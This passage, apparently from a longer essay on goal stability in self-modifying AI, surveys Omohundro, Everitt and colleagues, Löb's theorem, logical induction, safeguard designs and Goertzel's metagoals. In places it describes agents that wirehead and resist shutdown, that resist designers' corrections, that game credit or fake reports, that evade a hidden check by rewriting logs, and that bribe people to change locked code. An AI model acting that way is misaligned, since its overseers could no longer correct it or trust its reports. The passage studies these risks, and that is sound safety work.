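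Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gives the general form of this argument. He expects goal-seeking systems to improve themselves, and self-improving systems to express their goals as utility functions. Almost all such systems would then protect their utility functions from modification and guard against corruption of whatever measures their utility. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

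He also allows for exceptional systems that want to change their utility functions, which blackmail could produce. Suppose a blackmailer who can read the robot's code threatens to burn parcels unless the robot pays. If the robot rewrote its goal so that it no longer minded burned parcels, the blackmailer would see this and have no reason to make the threat. More parcels might then arrive, so the robot could serve its present goal better by changing it.

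Bill Hibbard put the main argument into mathematical form in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He proved that a certain kind of self-modifying agent will not change its utility function. The agent modifies itself only if the change strictly increases expected value, so it stays the same when the two options are tied. Hibbard's reason for this condition is that a change that improves nothing isn't worth the effort.

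### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues asked what happens without that condition. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. This overestimates what real agents can do, but if an agent with this much freedom is safe, a more limited one is too.

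Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose 100 games remain and a win is worth 1. The agent would win 60 games if it kept its present utility function and 5 if it replaced it.

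| Agent | Which goal judges the future? | Who does it expect to choose its future moves? | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Makes no difference | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Whatever the change turns it into | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because its future self will then give every position the highest score. Everitt and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal for such an agent in any environment. They warn that in the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards, and people might find it hard to stop the agent.

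The ignorant agent has the right goal but does not account for how changing itself will affect its play. It is therefore indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent makes neither mistake. It values an action *a* after a history *h* by

$$Q_t(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(hae) + \gamma \, V_t^{\pi'}(hae)\,\big]$$

Here *e* is what the agent perceives next, *u<sub>t</sub>* is its present utility function, and π′ is the policy the action installs. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the value of letting π′ take over, still measured by *u<sub>t</sub>*. The agent therefore evaluates the whole future by its present goal, and predicts that future using the policy that will actually be in control.

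By the main theorem, if an agent's first policy is optimal by this formula, every policy it later adopts does exactly as well by the original utility function as the first would have done. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, but it will not make a change that serves its original goal less well. Hibbard proved that a safe optimal policy exists. One also exists for ignorant agents, because they are indifferent to self-modification and might happen to leave themselves alone. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

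### What the theorem assumes

The agent has to find the best action every time and know which of its actions would modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues say the next step is to relax the assumption that the agent has this knowledge, since a real agent would have to learn what a change to its code does.

The theorem also requires "modification independence", which means that the utility function must not reward or punish self-modification in itself, and that a modification can affect the environment only through the agent's later actions. The blackmailer breaks this condition by reading the robot's code and acting on what it contains, so the theorem does not cover that case.

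The most problematic assumption is that the original utility function is correct. A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one, and it will resist designers who try to fix the mistake. Everitt and colleagues point out two related problems. An agent that is supposed to refine its utility function as it learns may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the change by its present utility function. An agent that is supposed to try unfamiliar actions may modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually seems wasteful by its present estimates.

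### When the agent makes small mistakes

Ben Goertzel, who researches general-purpose AI, described a different danger in a blog post, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008). He used "goal drift" to mean that a system gradually revises its code and the revisions inadvertently change its goals. The theorem doesn't cover this danger because it assumes a perfect forecaster, which would make no inadvertent changes.

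Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, put it back by letting the agent make errors. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choices have an expected value at most ε below the best available. With a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, the most that any agent can expect from the future is 1/(1 − γ). They prove that by step *t*, self-modification may have cost the agent as much as

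$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}}, \; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

compared with what its first policy would earn from that point on. The proof is short. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ when the agent looks ahead from the start. If the agent tolerates an error of ε at the start, it tolerates any later loss for which γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ is no more than ε, and δ can be large when *t* is large.

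With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the agent can expect at most 10 units, and the bound grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 11 | 0.29 | 3% |
| 21 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 31 | 2.36 | 24% |
| 41 | 6.77 | 68% |
| 45 | 10 | 100% |

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this bound. With these numbers, each version takes the useful action and hands over to the next for 44 steps, and every version from step 45 on takes a useless action. Discounted to the start, the loss is 0.9<sup>44</sup> × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the allowed error of 0.1. The first version can therefore approve the whole chain of successors while making what looks like a 1% mistake.

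Discounting makes the bound grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which is an 11% increase here. With γ at 0.99, it would grow by 1% a step, and the same ε would not permit a total loss until about step 690. If the builders care less about later steps, this growth is not a problem, because the discounted total is never more than ε below the best. Tětek and colleagues think it more likely that builders would add a discount factor for convenience, since planning for the distant future may take too much computing. The deterioration would then be real, though they stress that theirs is a worst-case result and does not mean every such agent will decline.

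Their other results are more favorable. An agent may optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong picture of the world or too short a time horizon. Self-modification does not make any of these errors worse over time, because the agent keeps choosing the changes that are best by its own nearly correct judgment. But an error that does not grow can still cause a large loss from the beginning. In one example, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step until a single bad event ends its rewards for good. One routine never causes the event, and another causes it 2% of the time. The agent believes that both carry a 1% risk, so it has no reason to avoid the dangerous one. With γ at 0.99, this one-point error can lose the agent about two-thirds of the reward it could have received, with or without self-modification.

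Errors can also build up without discounting if a system compares each new version only with the one before. Suppose an assistant's goal weights accuracy at 90% and speed at 10%. Each rewrite accidentally moves one point from accuracy to speed, and a check rejects any rewrite that moves more than two points. After 40 rewrites, accuracy's weight has fallen to 50%, and every rewrite has passed the check. A check against the original weights would have rejected the third rewrite. If each error had been equally likely to go in either direction, the typical drift after 40 rewrites would be about √40, or six points. Large drift therefore usually needs something that favors one direction, such as tests in which faster versions complete more tasks.

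### The Löbian obstacle

A system that proves each change safe would avoid such errors, but it runs into a problem when a change affects its own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

Suppose a machine takes an action only after proving, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. Suppose also that it is designing a faster successor that will follow the same rule, using the same *T*. The successor will face situations the machine cannot foresee, so the machine can't check each of the successor's actions in advance. It needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe.

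The obvious proof has two steps. The successor will take an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe. And if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe. The second step sounds trivial, but *T* usually cannot prove it. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that for any formal system containing enough arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and □*P* means "*T* proves *P*". So *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only for statements that it can already prove. If *T* could prove the second step for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, and a machine using *T* would approve any action, including opening a dam above a town.

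Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, applied to the false statement 0 = 1. "If *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the claim that *T* is consistent, so *T* can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

The machine can still trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> with an added axiom that everything *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and build *T*<sub>2</sub> and *T*<sub>3</sub> in the same way. A machine that uses *T*<sub>3</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>2</sub>, which can approve one that uses *T*<sub>1</sub>, which can approve one that uses *T*<sub>0</sub>. The process stops after these three successors. Each also has a weaker logic than its parent, when a self-improving system needs the logic to get stronger.

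Another way around the obstacle is to keep the proof checker fixed and let everything else change, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine then never has to approve a new checker, because its builders have already decided to trust the original. But the machine can never improve its basic logic, and its safety depends on the checker staying unchanged.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a system changes itself. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the goal, a system that made a million changes would have about a 37% chance of keeping it. Ordinary testing can't establish odds much better than one in a million, which is the best argument for proofs. The argument is weaker for a system that makes a few hundred changes and can return to an earlier version.

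### What later work has resolved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in simple settings but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. Researchers now treat this as part of the "tiling" problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a research project, Abram Demski explains that a set of properties tiles if, when both an agent and its successor have them, no self-modification will remove them. Demski regards self-trust as the bottleneck, since an agent that distrusts its future self has a motive to change it.

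Replacing proof with probability has helped. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that its later self will give a statement at least 90% probability, it gives that statement about 90% now. Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of self-trust, because the inductor never assumes that whatever it believes is true. But an inductor only forms beliefs, and its trust extends only to later stages of the same process. Abram Demski's research description for MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, lists as an open question when one inductor should trust another. In that project, one inductor would represent human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other would represent an AI's.

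A more recent theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gives conditions under which an agent sees no advantage in modifying itself. It assumes that the agent's probabilities are coherent and that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every consequence of its beliefs. No real program is logically omniscient. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens when the agent is slightly wrong about which option its future self will find best. The error carries over into the final guarantee without growing, so an agent that is wrong by at most ε should see at most ε to gain from modifying itself. That would still be a permanent weakness unless the error shrinks toward zero for every possible modification as the agent learns.

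There has therefore been much progress since 2013 on the logical part of the obstacle, at least for idealized reasoners. The results do not yet cover a program with limited computing power that must decide whether to trust a differently built successor.

### Why the favorable theorem does not cover Eurisko

Eurisko met almost none of the conditions for a realistic agent. It had no single utility function to preserve when it modified itself. Each unit had its own Worth, each task had its own priority, and Lenat added his own judgments in the morning. The program could also overwrite a Worth with a random number.

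Eurisko also did not forecast how a change would affect its goals. It learned that H12′ was useless by running it and checking the records. Before installing H59, a realistic agent that valued discoveries would have predicted that the change would bring no additional discoveries. It would also have predicted that deleting every machine-made heuristic would lose the useful ones.

Eurisko instead resembled the two unsafe agents. It made changes without allowing for their effect on its later behavior, as the ignorant agent does, and judged the results by whatever ratings and rules were in force afterwards, as the hedonistic agent does. Unlike either agent, it did not choose its changes to maximize anything overall. The argument for goal preservation applies to a program only once some part of it compares whole futures, so builders of simple systems cannot rely on that argument and have to supply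 safeguards themselves.

### What each safeguard freezes

The systems in earlier sections used six kinds of safeguard. Each keeps something fixed while the rest of the program changes:

| Safeguard | What it freezes | What can still drift | Would it have stopped H59? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected code, as in Eurisko's meta-level | The code that calculates scores | The records that this code reads | No, if rules could still write the list of discoverers |
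| Conserved credit, as in Hayek | The total amount of credit | Who receives it, if components can free ride or bid badly | No, splitting the points would only have slowed its rise |
| Rollback, as in the success-story algorithm | The earlier versions and the test for keeping a change | Anything that raises measured reward, or that arrives with a lucky change | Yes, given a reward from outside and no useful change made at the same time |
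| Proof, as in the Gödel machine | The goal as the axioms state it | Behavior in cases where the axioms are wrong | Yes, if the axioms referred to discoveries and not to signatures |
| Outside testing, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | The tests and the method of scoring | Whatever the tests do not measure | Only if someone tested the program with and without it |
| Human culling, as Lenat practiced it | Nothing in the program | Whatever the person does not notice | Yes, once its rating attracted attention |

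Human culling is the only one of the six that compares a rule directly with what the builders want. The other five compare it with something the builders wrote down, which may be incomplete. But culling takes a person's time. In one experiment, the learner that used the success-story algorithm changed its probabilities about 500,000 times. At a minute per change, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about four years to review them.

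Outside tests are much faster, but Wang and colleagues found that a program's own coding score is a weak guide to how well its descendants code. Tests of behavior may have the same limitation, because a version that behaves well may have an editing procedure that produces badly behaved successors.

Combining safeguards helps most when they rely on different evidence. If outside tests and rollback both rely on a log that the system writes, one false log would defeat both, as agent 114's missing markers would have done. A third safeguard that relied on the same log would add very little.

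### A frozen evaluator with a writable credit field

Protected code is the simplest of these safeguards, but it can fail even when it works as designed. Suppose a program has ten rules. Nine of them each make two discoveries per round and add their names only to their own discoveries. The tenth makes none, but it adds its name to the credit field of every discovery. The evaluator, which the program cannot change, gives a rule 10 points for each discovery that lists it. After each round, the program deletes the lowest-rated rule and copies the highest-rated one.

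In the first round, the honest rules make 18 discoveries and score 20 points each. The signing rule scores 180, so the program copies it and deletes an honest rule. If *k* is the number of signing rules, the number of discoveries is 2(10 − *k*), and the average rating of all ten rules is

$$2(10-k)(1+k)$$

| Round | Honest rules | Signing rules | Discoveries | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
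| 1 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 14 | 56 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 20 |

Over the first five rounds, the average rating rises by two-thirds while the number of discoveries falls by almost half. Anyone who watched only the ratings would think the program was improving. Discoveries fall even though no rule has changed the evaluator and every calculation is correct.

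If the frozen code also wrote the credit field, as Eurisko's meta-level would have needed to, the signing rule would score zero and disappear after the first round. An easier precaution is to have something outside the program count the discoveries. That count would drop from 18 to 16 in the second round, while the ratings went up.

The theorem about realistic agents has the same gap. Everitt and colleagues note that it covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. Their chess agent would refuse to replace its goal but might still alter the chess program to report false wins. If its utility function counts reported wins, a false report is worth as much as a true one. If the function instead refers to the agent's model of what happened on the board, as in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent gains nothing from a report it knows to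 be false.

### GOLEM

Some researchers have tried to build goal preservation into the overall design instead of adding safeguards to an existing program. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) proposes a "meta-architecture", a structure that builders could wrap around many different AI systems. The system inside could improve itself radically, while the structure around it is meant to preserve the initial goals. GOLEM also includes a powerful but narrow program that estimates probabilities. Such a design needs one because it must predict what a change will do before it can judge the change by the original goal.

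Goertzel aims for systems that are "probably beneficial, and almost surely not destructive". He argues informally but carefully that GOLEM may be able to preserve its goals, which is a much weaker claim than a theorem. GOLEM is closer to a realistic agent than Eurisko was, because it has an initial goal and a way to forecast, but it also has the realistic agent's weaknesses. Tětek and colleagues' result on wrong beliefs suggests that losses need not grow if the probability estimator makes small errors, but this result applies only if the rest of the system optimizes perfectly.

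A wrapper also needs something to keep it in place. Builders could lock it or make preserving it part of the system's goal. Locking it is open to objections that Goertzel himself later made.

### Goals about how goals change

Goertzel (2024) argues in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* that locked code and guardrails will fail for systems at or beyond the human level. The adaptable parts of a system will often develop ways around the fixed parts. A capable system could also get people or other AI systems to change the code it cannot change itself, by asking, bribing or negotiating. Human goals are ambiguous and keep evolving, so an exact copy of them would probably be incoherent. AI systems can guard one another reliably only if they have suitable motives.

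Agent 114 avoided a hidden check by changing its own log format, which is a small example of the first problem. The last objection applies more to AI guardians than to fixed tests, because a test script has no motives that could go wrong.

Goertzel proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. Some aim at goal stability, keeping the top-level goals roughly constant, while others aim at "moderated goal evolution", letting goals change at a modest pace. He wants builders to integrate the metagoals into the system's motives, self-model and reasoning instead of relying on a separate barrier to restrain it. He has in mind designs such as PRIMUS, in which explicit goals drive only part of the system's behavior and the rest comes from self-organization.

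The mathematics rests on theorems about fixed points. Let *F* be the process that turns a system's present state into its state after one round of revision. A fixed point is a state *x* that revision leaves alone, so that *F*(*x*) = *x*. By the contraction mapping theorem, if there is a number *c* below 1 such that

$$d\big(F(x), F(y)\big) \le c \, d(x, y)$$

for any two states, where *d* measures the distance between them, then there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated revision leads to it from any starting place. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over the states of an AI system. A metagoal should make revision contract on average, so that the system settles into a condition where its goals stay stable.

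A one-number example shows what this does and does not guarantee. Let *x* be the weight that a system gives to human safety, and suppose each revision changes it to

$$F(x) = 0.8x + 0.06$$

Two systems that start with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on safety move to 0.78 and 0.14, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64. Both end up at 0.3, where revision no longer changes the weight. The system that began at 0.9 then has a stable goal, but with only a third of its original weight on safety. The theorem guarantees that the process settles somewhere, but the builders also have to ensure that it settles close to the original goal.

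For moderated goal evolution, Goertzel also uses approximate versions of Schauder's theorem, which requires only that *F* be continuous and that the space of states have a suitable shape. The original theorem establishes that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it. The approximate versions search a grid of states for one that a revision moves by less than some small amount. This takes more computation, and Goertzel argues that a system able to do it would need a high degree of self-understanding. He suggests that a practical system might let its goals evolve when it can do so safely and keep them fixed when it is too uncertain.

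Goertzel concedes that the problem has no fully general and realistic solution, that his proofs are only sketches, and that metagoals would bias a system toward its creators' guidelines without guaranteeing that it follows them. He thinks developers can already experiment with metagoals in today's early systems. The hardest practical step may be showing that revision is a contraction, since nobody can write down *F* for a complex AI system.

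Limiting how far a goal can move in each revision also does not limit how far it can move in total. If a goal may move by at most 0.01 per revision on a scale from 0 to 1, it can cross the whole scale in 100 revisions. Goertzel accepts some change of this kind because he does not want to freeze a system's goals forever. But in his most flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure of distance also evolve. If each revision increased the permitted step by 10%, the step would be about ten times as large after 24 revisions, and every revision would still have counted as gradual by the standard that applied at the time.
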